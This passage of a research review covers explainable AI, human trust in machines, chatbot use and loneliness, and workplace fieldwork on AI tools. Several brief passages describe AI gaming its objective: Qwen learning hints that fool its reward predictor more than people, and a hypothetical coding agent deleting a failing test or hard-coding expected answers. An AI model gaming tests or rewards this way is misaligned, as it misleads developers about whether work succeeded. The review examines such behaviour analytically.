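Next, 2,452 volunteers saw these texts with the hints beside them and made 21,263 decisions about whether a human or an AI had written them. They were right 51.3% of the time, barely better than chance. They recognized 61.2% of the human texts but only 41.2% of the AI ones.

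Shu and colleagues used these decisions to train a small predictor that takes a text and a set of hints and estimates the probability that a person will answer "AI". They tested it on texts left out of its training, where one of two sets of hints had led to more correct decisions than the other. It picked the more helpful set 64% of the time (counting ties as half), and 72% when the gap was large.

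The predictor then stood in for readers while Shu and colleagues trained the model that would write the final hints, a version of the open-weight model Qwen. For each text in a fresh batch, Qwen wrote eight sets of hints. The predictor estimated how likely a person was to decide correctly with each set, and the training made Qwen more likely to write hints like those that scored well. The score was

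Reward = log (predicted probability that a reader decides correctly)

with small penalties for length and for straying too far from the original model. The logarithm punishes the worst hints most. With natural logarithms, a fall in the probability from 0.8 to 0.5 lowers the reward by 0.47, while a fall from 0.5 to 0.2 lowers it by 0.92.

Finally, 1,277 new people judged 678 new texts in a randomized experiment. They were right 63.8% of the time with the trained hints, 51.2% with hints from the untrained Qwen, and 50.2% with no hints. The last two figures are better comparisons than the 51.3% from the collection phase, which came from other people, texts and models. Shu and colleagues did not run all the conditions at the same time, which weakens the randomization a little. But they found a similar gain on a second task, deciding whether a Democrat or a Republican gave a speech in the US Congress,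 where accuracy was 50.7% without hints and 61.7% with trained ones.

Training on people's preferences helped much less. Shu and colleagues collected 18,891 choices between pairs of explanations and trained another version of Qwen to produce the preferred kind. Readers preferred its hints to those from the model without this training 62% of the time, but people who used its hints made the right decision only about 54% of the time.

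It is less clear what people learned from the successful hints. One AI-written post described its author as "pumped but pretty nervous". A hint can present that phrase as a suspiciously neat contrast, which suggests an AI, or as informal emotional language, which suggests a person. For AI-written texts, 81% of the hints trained on human decisions pointed towards an AI, compared with fewer than 40% of the hints from every other version. Someone who always followed the trained hints would have been right on roughly 81% of the AI texts, while the participants were right on 61%. The hints may therefore have worked largely as implicit recommendations. If accuracy is all that matters, an open recommendation would be better, because a version of Qwen trained to make the decision itself was right 85.6% of the time.

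An explanation's faithfulness also has no effect on the reward, which depends only on what readers decide. Whoever runs the training chooses which decision counts as a success. A lender could use the same procedure to write refusal letters that make applicants less likely to appeal. In 2024, Zhuoyan Li and Ming Yin had already used models of human behaviour to alter explanations to steer people towards chosen decisions.

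### Simulated participants

Collecting the human decisions took four months. Having a language model play the participants would be much faster, and Shu and colleagues tested whether this would work. They prompted Qwen to answer as a person would, collected the same number of decisions from it, and repeated the rest of the procedure.

| | Real people | Simulated people |
|---|---|---|
| Recognized human texts | 61.2% | 86.5% |
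| Recognized AI texts | 41.2% | 66.4% |
| Right overall | 51.3% | 76.4% |
| Accuracy of new readers, using hints trained on these decisions | 63.8% | 55.2% |

The hints trained on simulated people helped real readers, but achieved only about a third of the improvement over no hints (5.0 points out of 13.6). Shu and colleagues suspect that the simulated people did too well because Qwen can already recognize AI writing. A hint that confuses a real reader doesn't harm a simulated reader who never needed it, so the simulated decisions contain little information about which hints people need.

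The same problem could affect any test of explanations on simulated users. An explanation is for someone who lacks information that the system has, and a language model playing that person may already have it. Shu and colleagues tried only one simple prompt, which asked for a one-word answer. A more elaborate simulation might behave more like a person.

Shu and colleagues' predictor was also a stand-in for people, but it was fitted to thousands of real decisions. In the final experiment, it correctly predicted that readers would be right 55.1% of the time with the hints Qwen wrote after training on simulated people. For the hints Qwen wrote after training on the predictor's own scores, it predicted 71.2%, but readers achieved 63.7% before statistical adjustment. Qwen had learned to write hints that worked better on the predictor than on people, and Shu and colleagues could measure the difference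 only because they also tested the hints on people.

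## Theories and studies of trust and attachment to machines

Most participants in the experiments on explanations used a system only once. Someone who uses the same assistant every day forms an opinion of it, and that opinion affects how closely she checks its next explanation. Papers on XAI often cite trust as the reason for explaining AI systems. Their theories of trust come from research on managers, pilots and machine operators, and these theories differ on how an explanation could affect trust.

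### Trust in people and in automation

In 1995, Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman defined trust between people in organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable to someone's actions, whether or not one can monitor or control that person. They argued that trust depends on beliefs about the other person's *ability* (she is competent), *benevolence* (she means me well) and *integrity* (she keeps to principles I accept).

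The theory predicts that evidence for one of these beliefs will do little to reassure someone who doubts another. A refused applicant may accept that the lender's formula predicts defaults well but still suspect that the lender wants to push her towards a more expensive loan. A chart of the factors behind her score is evidence about the formula's ability, but she doubts benevolence, which only the lender can have.

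Engineering psychologists needed a theory that would also cover autopilots and control rooms. In a 2004 review, John Lee and Katrina See based trust in automation on the system's performance, the process by which it works and the purpose its designers had in mind. They wanted trust to match what a system can do and to be specific to the situation. Suppose the loan officer's AI is right about 48 of 50 applicants with salaries and 32 of 50 who are self-employed. If the officer has 80% confidence in every recommendation, her confidence is right on average, but too low for the salaried applicants and too high for the self-employed ones. A good explanation would raise her trust in some recommendations and lower it in others, so her average trust might not change.

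In 1997, Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley named two errors people make in relying on automation. *Misuse* is relying on it too much, and *disuse* is neglecting it when it would have helped. False alarms often cause disuse, since operators tend to ignore or switch off a warning that keeps sounding for no reason.

Parasuraman and Riley used a third term, *abuse*, for cases where designers and managers automate a task without considering how this affects the people who work with the system. If a lender gives its loan officers two minutes per application, they will follow the AI whatever they think of it, and explaining the model won't help.

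### Trusting a machine or only relying on it

In *Trust and Antitrust* (1986), the philosopher Annette Baier distinguished trust from mere reliance. She argued that trusting someone means depending on their good will, which is why trust can be betrayed. Immanuel Kant's neighbours, by contrast, could rely on his regular habits to tell the time. If he had slept in one day, they might have been disappointed, but he would not have betrayed them.

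If Baier is right, nobody can trust a loan formula, because it has no good will to depend on. Mark Ryan drew the same conclusion about AI in general in 2020. Ryan argues that AI has no feelings towards anyone and cannot answer for what it does, so people can rely on it but not trust it. Ryan also worries that talk of "trustworthy AI" takes attention away from the companies that are responsible. C. Thi Nguyen disagrees, arguing that to trust something is to stop questioning it. A climber trusts her rope in this way when she puts her weight on it without deliberating.

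Nguyen and Ryan disagree partly about the word "trust", and both can be right about something. Nguyen describes a state that people do get into with software, and an explanation has to interrupt that state at the right moments to prevent errors. Ryan is right that a loan applicant with a grievance should take it to the lender.

### Warranted trust

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Jacovi, Miller and colleagues, 2020) adapts an account of trust between people to machines, keeping the idea that trust requires vulnerability. A loan officer can trust a credit score only if she knows that it might be wrong and that a mistake would harm her. By this definition, researchers who ask people whether they trust a model on a trivial task are not measuring trust. In this account, trust also requires a *contract*, a stated expectation such as "this model does not discriminate by race". A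 model is trustworthy with respect to a contract if it can fulfil that contract.

Trust is *warranted* if the model's trustworthiness causes it. Suppose the officer trusts a model because its screen design is polished. Well-funded projects tend to have both good screens and good models, so the model may in fact be trustworthy. But her trust is unwarranted, because it would stay the same if someone replaced the model with a worse one. *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction* (2023) likewise notes that trust can be appropriate without being warranted.

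The definition suggests an experiment in which researchers measure people's trust, make the model better or worse, and measure trust again. The study in which researchers secretly gave a system black-and-white pictures came close, and the system's explanations did not help people notice the handicap.

Warranted trust can come from evidence of how a model behaves, such as test results or an expert's report. It can also come from understanding how the model reasons and finding that this matches one's own idea of good reasoning. Explanations can support the second kind of trust, but only in people who already have such an idea. A layperson can follow every step of a short, clear set of rules for diagnosing a rare disease and still have nothing to compare the rules with.

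On this account, XAI should also aim to increase *distrust* of models that cannot keep their contracts, though few papers on trust have this aim. The definition requires trust to respond to trustworthiness but does not specify by how much. If a model's accuracy falls from 90% to 60% and the officer's confidence in it falls from 95% to 90%, her trust has responded but is still far too high. The definition therefore also needs Lee and See's requirement that trust match capability.

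Jacovi, Miller and colleagues limit their definition of trust in AI to systems to which the user attributes intentions and humanlike reasoning, and suggest that trust in other automation can count as reliance. Under this definition, whether the officer trusts her software or only relies on it depends on what she thinks it is. People's behaviour towards computers does not always match what they say computers are.

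### Manners towards computers

Clifford Nass and Youngme Moon's *Machines and Mindlessness* (2000) reviewed experiments in which people applied social rules to desktop computers. In one, participants worked with a computer and then rated its performance. Those who entered their ratings on the same computer were kinder than those who used another computer or paper, just as people rate a teacher more kindly when the teacher asks than when a colleague does. In another, computers with recorded male and female voices tutored people. Participants thought the female-voiced computer taught love and relationships better, and took praise more seriously in a male voice. Yet participants denied that anyone would be polite to a computer or apply stereotypes to it.

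Nass and Moon took their explanation from Langer, whose photocopier experiment suggested that people often respond to the form of a request. They argued that a voice or a turn-taking conversation sets off a social habit before people stop to think that they are dealing with a machine.

Attempts to repeat the politeness result have had mixed success. Mikael Goldstein and colleagues found no politeness towards small handheld computers in 2002, while Laura Hoffmann and colleagues did find it towards an animated character in 2009. Evelien Heyselaar repeated the original desktop experiment in 2023 and did not find the effect. Heyselaar suggests that people treat a technology socially only while it is new. Alternatively, the original experiments, which were small, may have overstated the effect. One failed replication is not enough to tell which explanation is correct.

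Chatbots give people far more to respond to than desktop computers do. In *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) found that 44% of people chose to say goodbye to an AI after a month of conversations, even though doing so took extra time. People who had talked to the AI only once were about half as likely to do so. If people said goodbye merely out of habit, the two groups should have done so at similar rates, so the difference suggests that something else develops with time. However, people were not randomly assigned to have one conversation or many.

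### When people see a mind

Nicholas Epley, Adam Waytz and John Cacioppo proposed in 2007 that people attribute human qualities to a thing when it readily reminds them of a person, when they want to predict or control something they don't understand, and when they lack human company. Waytz and colleagues later found that people whose computers malfunctioned more often were more likely to say the machines seemed to have minds of their own. Epley and colleagues found that lonelier people gave more humanlike descriptions of gadgets, including an alarm clock on wheels that rolls away from its owner.

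A chatbot can meet all of these conditions because it talks, its users can't see how it works, and it is available at any hour. The theory also makes a prediction about XAI that is worth testing. If people attribute minds to things partly to make sense of behavior they can't predict, a good explanation of how a model works should make the model seem less like a person.

In *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025), Rose Guingrich and Michael Graziano randomly assigned 183 people to chat with an AI companion or play word games every day for 21 days. According to the summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), people who wanted more social connection saw the chatbot as more human, and those who saw it as more human reported larger effects on their interactions with other people. The random assignment does not show that these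 links are causal, because it did not determine how much people wanted connection. The comparison between the randomized groups showed no overall difference in loneliness or relationships. The word games were more habit-forming than the companion.

Attributing a mind to a machine may also be a sensible strategy. The philosopher Daniel Dennett described three ways to predict what something will do: from its physics, from what its designers built it to do, or from the beliefs and desires it ought to have if it were rational. He called the third the *intentional stance*, and it is the only practical choice against a chess program. A player assumes that the program wants to win and has noticed the threat to its queen, without having to decide whether the program is conscious.

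Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle reported in 2019 that people explain the behaviour of robots and of other people with the same set of concepts, including beliefs and desires, though they use them at somewhat different rates. De Graaf and Malle had argued in 2017 that, because people explain robots this way, robots should explain their own behaviour in the same terms, using the distinction between reasons and mere causes that Malle had drawn for human action.

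### Explaining a model by its goals

Explanations that refer to what an AI system wants are easy to understand, but they can be false. If an AI agent repairing a program deletes a test that the program keeps failing, a developer might say that the agent wanted the program to pass its tests. This implies that if she prevents the deletion, the agent will look for another way to pass, perhaps by writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. A rival explanation is that the agent learned from many projects in which programmers delete outdated tests. This implies that the agent will leave the test alone if a comment marks it as current.

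The developer can try both. If the agent finds a new route to the same result each time she blocks the old one, "wanted" summarises its behaviour well and will help her predict what it does next. The loan formula fails this test because it doesn't look for another reason to refuse the applicant if her missed payment turns out to be an error.

A statement about goals can also imply more than the writer has evidence for. "The assistant recommends this fund because it wants what is best for you" asserts benevolence, one of the beliefs on which people base their trust in one another. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) lists humanlike language among the features of language models that can lead to overreliance. The developer can avoid this by stating only what she has tested: the agent makes tests pass by any available means,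 including deleting them.

### A month of conversations with ChatGPT

An attitude that grows with time has to be studied over a long period. In *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use*, a trial by MIT and OpenAI, Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025) asked 981 adults to talk to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. They randomly assigned each person a mode (text, a neutral voice or an emotionally engaging voice) and a type of topic (personal, impersonal or freely chosen). They measured loneliness, time spent with other people, problematic use and emotional dependence, which includes distress at being separated from the chatbot.

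By the end of the month, participants were on average slightly less lonely and socialized slightly less. Every group used the chatbot, so the trial cannot show whether the chatbot caused either change. Fang and colleagues mention holidays and the season as other possible causes.

The random assignment does allow comparisons between versions of the chatbot. People who used either voice were a little less lonely and less dependent than people who used text. People assigned personal topics were a little lonelier than people who chose their own, but less dependent. These differences were tiny. The estimates for loneliness were 0.03 or 0.04 on a scale from 1 to 4. They also come from an analysis that adjusts for how long people talked, which the versions affected. People spent 6.2 minutes a day with the engaging voice and 4.4 with text. Adjusting for something the treatment has changed can hide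 part of its effect and bring back differences between groups that randomization had removed.

The clearest pattern was that people who talked to the chatbot for longer ended the month lonelier, more dependent on it and less sociable, even after adjustment for how they had started. Average use ranged from about one minute a day to nearly 28. But participants chose how long to talk, so longer use may not have caused these outcomes. Someone whose relationship ended in the second week might well use ChatGPT more and also finish the month lonelier, and adjusting for her answers on the first day would not account for the breakup.

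Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, used the same month of data to study whether people prefer to discuss their troubles with a person or an AI. Daily conversations shifted their preferences towards AI and away from other people, but only when the conversations were personal. In two further experiments, participants said whether they would rather discuss an emotional experience with a person or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to talk to one or the other for five minutes. They rated the AI's support as better only if they had preferred an AI. Yet talking to an AI made people more willing to choose one in future, even if they had preferred a person. Because the assignment was random, participants' original preferences can't explain that result.

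### Life with and without a chatbot

Fréget, Reshef and Senik (2026), in *Do Personal AI Conversations Reduce Loneliness?*, asked some French adults to hold at least one personal conversation a day with an AI of their choice for 28 days. They compared these adults with a control group that carried on as usual, a comparison the MIT and OpenAI trial lacked. The French trial had 12,365 participants, according to Osmonbekov (2026) in the *Fortune* article *Talking to a bot might feel good in the moment*. Those who talked to an AI became lonelier, less satisfied with life and more depressed in mood than the control group, and ate more dinners alone.

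This is good evidence that asking people to confide in a chatbot makes them worse off on average, but weaker evidence about people who seek one out. Many participants talked to an AI only because economists had asked them to, and the experiments by Shi and colleagues suggest that people get more from an AI they have chosen.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either two weeks or one day, and used software to block more than thirty of these assistants. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group and met more people in person. This is surprising because 84% of the participants used ChatGPT mainly for productivity, and few of their conversations were about relationships. Some said they had asked friends or colleagues questions they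 would normally have asked an AI.

The effect on loneliness was 0.10 standard deviations. If loneliness scores follow a bell curve, a random person from the two-week group would be less lonely than a random person from the one-day group about 53% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no effect. Two weeks after the experiment, the gap was 0.16 standard deviations, but by then about a quarter of the two-week group and a third of the one-day group had dropped out. Participants also knew what they had given up and may have expected to feel better for it.

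UBC's *Texting with a stranger beats a chatbot at easing loneliness* (2026) describes a trial in which 296 first-year students spent two weeks texting another student they didn't know, chatting with a supportive AI friend called Sam, or writing one sentence a day in a journal. Only texting the other student reduced loneliness. Sam's messages expressed more empathy than the human partners' did, and talking to Sam left students in a less negative mood than writing in the journal, but no less lonely. Ruo-Ning Li, who led the study, suggests that people also need a chance to give support, which a chatbot doesn't let them do.

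Studies that measured how people felt immediately after talking to a chatbot found more favourable results. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), Julian De Freitas and colleagues had people talk to a chatbot every day for a week and found that they were less lonely after the conversations than before them. Knowledge at Wharton describes a related experiment in which 15 minutes with an empathetic chatbot helped about as much as 15 minutes with a person. These findings are compatible with the French result, because a conversation can relieve loneliness briefly without reducing it in the long term. In the week-long study, loneliness also declined gradually among people who never used the chatbot, perhaps because the researchers' daily questions felt like someone checking in.

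### Which comes first

Researchers can't easily assign people to years of companionship with an AI, so the longest studies follow people who chose it. In *Living with AI Companions*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, a service that offers chatbots with personalities, and 439 of them again about a year later. People who were more involved with the chatbots at the second survey spent less time with others in person and had lower well-being. Zhang and colleagues interpret this as AI displacing human company. But they measured time with others only in the second survey, so the data fit equally well with people turning to chatbots because they had less company. The people who returned had also started with lower well-being than those who dropped out.

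In *How Does Turning to AI for Companionship Predict Loneliness and Vice Versa?*, Dunigan Folk and Elizabeth Dunn followed more than 2,000 adults in four countries for a year. When they measured loneliness with a single question about emotional isolation, increased use of chatbots for company predicted increased loneliness. With a broader and more stable measure of social connection, they found only that people who felt less connected went on to use chatbots more. They call their analysis exploratory.

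Lonely people seem to seek out chatbots, which probably explains part of the link between heavy use and loneliness. The French and deactivation trials make it unlikely that this explains the whole link. Nobody can yet say how much of it is due to heavy use itself, because no trial has randomly assigned people to heavy use.

### Warmth and belief in consciousness

Kirk and colleagues made five versions of an AI model, whose manner ranged from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. They did this by adding a pattern to the model's activations or subtracting it, a technique from interpretability research. They then randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to each talk to one version every weekday for four weeks. The table compares the warmer versions with the colder ones on ratings out of 100.

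| What people rated | Difference with a warmer AI |
|---|---|
| How engaging it was | +7.4 |
| How helpful it was | +0.2 (not significant) |
| Sadness when conversations ended | +6.0 |
| More like a friend than a tool | +14.5 |
| Whether AI seems conscious | +11.0 |
| Whether AI really is conscious | +4.9 |

The warmer versions were 11 points more engaging than the colder ones in the first conversation but only 4 points more engaging in the twentieth, while people's sadness at parting grew. About 23% of participants came to want the AI more while liking it less. This pattern is Kirk and colleagues' own category, not a clinical diagnosis. They estimate that one more person showed it for every 23 people given a warmer version instead of a colder one. After a month, the warmer versions had made no detectable difference to emotional or social health.

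Kirk and colleagues warn developers that preferences collected in single conversations overestimate how much people will like a warm AI in the long run. The same caution applies to most user studies of explanations, which also last one session. A friendly explanation that users prefer in such a study may lose much of its appeal within a month.

The shift in beliefs about consciousness is relevant to a dispute over whether developers should care about their models' welfare. In October 2026 Anthropic announced a ban on sustained and needless cruelty towards its models, to apply only in extreme cases. According to Business Standard's *Can AI 'feel' pain?* (2026), the company is highly uncertain whether its models have moral status. The argument for a ban under such uncertainty is that it would barely affect ordinary users and would prevent a real wrong if the models can suffer. Mustafa Suleyman,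 the head of AI at Microsoft, holds that the models are not conscious and cannot suffer, and TechSpot reported in December that he called protecting their welfare "very dangerous". He argues that a model that learns in training that its welfare matters will be very hard to control. Someone could accept this objection to a way of training models and still support a rule about how users behave. Neither side can rely on users' impressions from conversation, because Kirk and colleagues made people more inclined to believe that AI is conscious just by changing how warmly a model talked.

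## Observation of explanations in workplaces and institutions

In most of the trials so far, researchers decided which system people used and for how long. At work, managers choose the system, deadlines limit how long people can spend on it, and staff may quietly ignore it. Sociologists and anthropologists study how people use these systems at work by interviewing them and watching them do their jobs, sometimes for months.

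### A photocopier that gave instructions

One of the first such studies was of a large, complicated photocopier that Xerox had in the early 1980s. The copier had an "expert help system", which *Human-Machine Reconfigurations* describes as a computer meant to teach people how to use the machine. Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist at the company's research centre in Palo Alto, analysed videotapes of people using the copier for the first time and published the results in *Plans and Situated Actions* (1985).

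The copier could detect only a few actions, such as raising the cover or pressing a button. Its program matched these to a likely plan, then used that plan to interpret whatever the person did next. Suchman transcribed the sessions in columns, which separated the actions the machine could detect from everything else people said and did. Suppose two people copy a page, find it too faint and decide to start again. The copier can't detect their discussion. When they raise the cover, it displays the next step of the job they just abandoned, and they may take this as advice about the faint copy.

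Some people wrongly concluded from an instruction that they had made a mistake. Others made a mistake that neither they nor the machine detected, and got the wrong result by following sensible instructions. In *On rereading*, Duguid (2013) summarizes the finding that the interactions rarely followed either the machine's plan or the person's.

Suchman argued that people keep adjusting to what happens rather than simply carrying out plans. A designer who writes an explanation in advance therefore has to guess the situation in which someone will read it. For example, a lender's letter might compare a loan applicant with the average borrower when she is thinking of her neighbour, and the lender won't be there to notice her confusion and explain the decision differently. A chatbot could ask which comparison she means, though it could still use only what she thought to type.

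### Secrecy, skill and scale

In a 2016 article, *How the Machine 'Thinks'*, the sociologist Jenna Burrell distinguished three reasons why people can't see how a system reaches its decisions. A company may keep the system secret, most people lack the skill to read code, and a machine-learning model may be too large and complicated for even a skilled reader with full access to follow.

These obstacles need different remedies. A court can order a lender to disclose its model, and a consumer group can hire someone who reads code. Neither remedy would have helped explain the ImageNet network, because its makers already had every parameter. Explanation methods mainly address the obstacle of scale, so they don't help an applicant whose lender declines to use them or doesn't share the results.

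In *Seeing without knowing*, Mike Ananny and Kate Crawford set out ten limitations of transparency and criticize the assumption that anyone who can see a system can also govern it. Once the lender has printed the loan formula on the letter, for example, none of Burrell's obstacles remains. An applicant who thinks the cut-off of 3 is too high can now say exactly what she objects to, but the lender doesn't have to change it. *Transparent to whom* argues that holding an algorithm to account requires a critical audience. For the loan formula, that might be a regulator or a journalist with the time and knowledge to question it.

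Explanations are still worth giving, but this is a reason to do more than explain. The applicant whose record contained another customer's missed payment needed an explanation to spot the error, but she also needed someone at the lender with the authority to correct it.

### Courts and newsrooms

The sociologist Angèle Christin observed five newsrooms in Paris and New York between 2011 and 2015, and from 2015 studied three American criminal courts and a French one. Stanford News' *Stanford scholar analyzes responses to algorithms in journalism, criminal justice* (2017) summarizes her findings. Newsroom managers installed software that showed how many people were reading each article, and encouraged writers to follow the figures. Some writers avoided the software on principle, and one told Christin that looking at it was stressful. In the courts, many judges and prosecutors didn't use the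 scores that predict whether a defendant will reoffend or fail to appear. Many court staff doubted the reliability of tools made by private companies. One former prosecutor preferred to look at how people had behaved, and called the data behind the scores controversial.

Managers, meanwhile, often described their organizations as modern and data-driven. A researcher who had only asked managers, or counted how many computers had the software, would have concluded that it was a success. Most experiments would also miss the problem, because they show participants the AI's answer and little else. An explanation of how the program combined its data would not have satisfied the prosecutor, who objected to the data itself.

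*Escaping the "Interpreter's Trap"* describes the opposite danger, summarizing a case study of COMPAS, a program that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. A judge who follows a high score can present the decision as scientific, while a judge who departs from it has to justify the departure and may be blamed if the decision turns out badly. An explanation such as "prior arrests" makes following the score easier to defend, although it doesn't supply a legal reason that another court could review. A judge can use the explanation as a defense without understanding the model any better.

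The COMPAS study theorizes about the pressures on judges but doesn't measure how often they give in to them, so it can't outweigh Christin's fieldwork. Both could be right about different cases. A judge might leave the score in the file in most cases and cite it when releasing someone would be controversial. To test this, a researcher would have to follow the same judges through both kinds of case.

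### Radiologists who examined the AI's marks

In *To Engage or Not to Engage with AI for Critical Judgments*, Lebovitz, Lifshitz-Assaf and Levina (2022) compared departments within one institution. Starting in January 2019, they spent more than 500 hours over ten months in a large American teaching hospital, which they call Urbanside. They followed 40 radiologists and took notes on over 1,000 diagnoses. Three departments used AI tools that were based on neural networks and had good published results, but didn't give reasons for their outputs.

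| | Lung cancer | Breast cancer | Bone age in children |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors examined | A CT scan in thin slices | Mammograms, in under three minutes on average | One X-ray of a hand |
| AI produced | Circles around possible nodules | Shapes around possible cancers | An age, and "normal" or "abnormal" |
| When the AI disagreed | Doctors investigated each mark and often changed their diagnosis | Doctors usually glanced at the mark and dismissed it | Doctors did not investigate the result or work it into their own judgement |

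The radiologists formed their own opinions before looking at the AI's. Buçinca and colleagues had tested a similar step, meant to make people think, and found that it reduced overreliance on AI. At Urbanside, the step often left doctors with two conflicting opinions, because the AI disagreed with them in most of the cases that Lebovitz and colleagues observed in each of the three departments.

The lung specialists resolved the conflict by going back to the scan. A white spot that continues from one slice to the next is probably a blood vessel, while one that stops abruptly may be a nodule. One doctor examined three circles he hadn't expected, accepted two and rejected the third. Another called a technician when the AI results failed to load, and was reluctant to write her report without them. These doctors never learned how the AI worked, but they could check its answers, which Fok and Weld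 thought an explanation must let people do. A circle without further explanation was enough because the scan contained the evidence.

The breast specialists had a harder question. They could see the tissue the AI had marked, but whether it was malignant was often open to interpretation. One wanted to know why the tool had marked some calcium deposits and not others, and said, "They all look identical to me". In Lipton's terms, she was asking a contrastive question and had already named the foil, the deposits left unmarked. The bone specialists wanted something closer to a feature attribution. They relied mainly on the fingers, and one said they might disagree with the AI if it was using the wrist. If researchers had tested a single kind of explanation on all 40 radiologists, they could easily have found a small average benefit and missed these differences.

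Lebovitz and colleagues attribute the lung department's success to its habit of questioning the AI's results, which busy doctors had to make time for. But the departments also differed in their images, tasks and tools, and comparing only three of them can't separate the effects of these differences. The breast specialists may have been right to dismiss most marks, since the tool often flagged harmless tissue, but nobody followed the patients long enough to find out. In one case, a doctor worried about an area the tool had not marked. A colleague judged it benign after further images, so the tool may have been right, though the colleague could also have been wrong.

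The balance may have changed since 2019. Knowable Magazine's *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs* describes AI that now matches or exceeds radiologists' performance, so dismissing its results could do more harm than it did at Urbanside.

### How far a few sites can take the argument

Fieldwork is better at finding out how something happens than how common it is. The Urbanside study describes the steps by which a doctor turns an unexplained circle into a revised diagnosis, and it refutes any general claim that professionals can't use an AI that gives no reasons. But it can't show what share of hospitals resemble the lung department, and Christin's study of nine sites can't show how many courts ignore their risk scores. Researchers can also usually study only the institutions that let them in.

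Nisbett and Wilson identified a further weakness of interviews, which is that the reasons people give for their actions may not be the real ones. A prosecutor who says she ignores a score because of its data may be giving the reason that sounds most respectable. Observation lets a researcher compare what people say with what they do. Lebovitz and colleagues also had an unusual advantage because Urbanside's radiologists trained students and often explained their reasoning aloud as part of the job, so the researchers didn't have to ask them to. Even so, doctors may be more careful with an audience than when they work alone.

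Experiments could test explanations drawn from fieldwork. For example, a hospital could give a random half of its breast specialists extra time for each mark and count how often they changed their diagnosis. If they still dismissed the marks, lack of time would not be the main reason.

### Explanations inside organizations

Interviewers can cover more sites than observers. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment* drew on interviews with about 50 people at roughly 30 organizations, including some 20 data scientists whose teams didn't yet use explanation tools. It lists eight examples of explanations in use. Engineers read the explanations in five, and professionals such as loan officers read them in three. None went to the people the decisions affected. One organization used counterfactual explanations for a model concerning access to Medicare, the US public health insurance programme,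 but gave them to engineers.

The interviews help to explain why. Organizations generally treated their own experts' judgement as the standard for a good explanation. An explanation that contradicted the experts could help engineers find a fault in the model, such as an accidental correlation it had learned, but the organization would probably not want to send it to a customer. Some explanations also took too long to compute or risked revealing private data. Most of the organizations that used explanations belonged to the Partnership on AI, a non-profit that promotes good practice, so they were probably more interested in explanation than other organizations. The interviews took place before 2020, and practice may have changed since.

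Users may also need information that no analysis of the model could provide. In *Expanding Explainability*, Ehsan, Liao and colleagues (2021) imagine a software seller whose AI tool recommends a price and gives sound technical reasons for it. The seller follows the advice and loses the customer to a competitor. Knowing how colleagues had handled similar recommendations might have prevented this. Ehsan and colleagues propose *social transparency*, or showing who did what with the AI's earlier advice, when, and why. For example, a loan officer might read that a colleague overruled the AI in March because it had treated a seasonal worker as unemployed, and that the borrower has repaid on time since.

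*Explainable AI Reloaded* (2024) points out that this works even if the model is completely opaque, because it adds information about people. The evidence is thin, though. Ehsan and colleagues interviewed 29 AI users and practitioners about an invented sales tool and concluded that such records could improve decisions and help people trust the AI to the right degree, but they did not test them in a working system. The loan officer might also give one colleague's memorable story more weight than hundreds of routine cases in which the AI was right, and staff may hesitate to overrule the AI if their names stay attached to the result.

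Some workplaces already share such knowledge in conversation. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (Herrmann, 2026) uses two case studies to describe ten ways of organizing AI for predictive maintenance, the repair of machines before they fail. Specialists often have to interpret the output together and then adapt their procedures, which takes effort that managers must agree to fund. For the thesis *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts* (2024), Auste Simkute studied scientists and AI developers at work, and argues that training and continuing contact with developers should come before explanations. If Herrmann and Simkute are right, most experiments on explanations left out the conditions under which people learn to use them, since participants worked alone and usually for a single session.

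### People who explain on the machine's behalf

When software doesn't explain its decisions, customers ask whoever is nearest. For *Frontstage Mediation Work*, Sohn, Kwak and colleagues (2026) interviewed 16 drivers at Shucle, a South Korean service run by Hyundai in which passengers with different destinations share a vehicle. Software matches the passengers and changes the route as new requests arrive. It optimizes for the whole group's efficiency, so a decision that meets that goal can still make a passenger late.

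The drivers had little training in how the software worked and limited access to its reasoning, but passengers expected them to explain it. One driver told passengers that the route had changed because someone else had joined. Another said that the software had chosen the most efficient route overall. Both explanations may well be true, but the drivers gave them largely to avoid conflict. Passengers rated each ride, and the ratings counted towards the drivers' evaluations.

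Some of the consequences were unrelated to explanation. Drivers watched passengers in the mirror for signs of annoyance and apologized for delays they hadn't caused. One admitted to speeding to make up lost time. A test of how well passengers understood the route would not have detected this behavior. The company's records might show that a driver left the assigned route, but not the reason.

Sohn and colleagues call their analysis preliminary. It covers one service and relies on drivers' self-reports, from interviews held less than two years after the service launched in 2021. The researchers suggest that bank staff may do similar work when they deliver a loan refusal produced by software. If so, an applicant who asks an officer at the counter may get an improvised answer, even if the official letter is faithful.

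Giving staff an explanation doesn't guarantee that they will examine the decision more closely. *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling* (2026) tested a prototype that recommended changes to shift plans. People liked the explanations, but these did not significantly change how often they accepted the recommendations or how confident they felt. Eye tracking showed that they looked more at the explanation and less at the shift plan they were supposed to be judging, which an observer in the room would probably not have noticed.

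Language models could adapt explanations to each worker. *Leveraging generative AI for human understanding* (2025) used fieldwork in German home care to work out what such explanations would need to do. Workers there differ in language and technical skills, and make serious decisions under time pressure. The fieldwork identified these needs but didn't test whether a language model's explanations meet them. *From Tool to Agent* (2026) finds that workers' concerns about explanation also depend on how authority and accountability are divided between them and the AI. A carer who asks a chatbot to draft a note may want to know where a fact came from, while one whose shifts are assigned by an AI may want to know who can change them.

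### Explanation as a legal right

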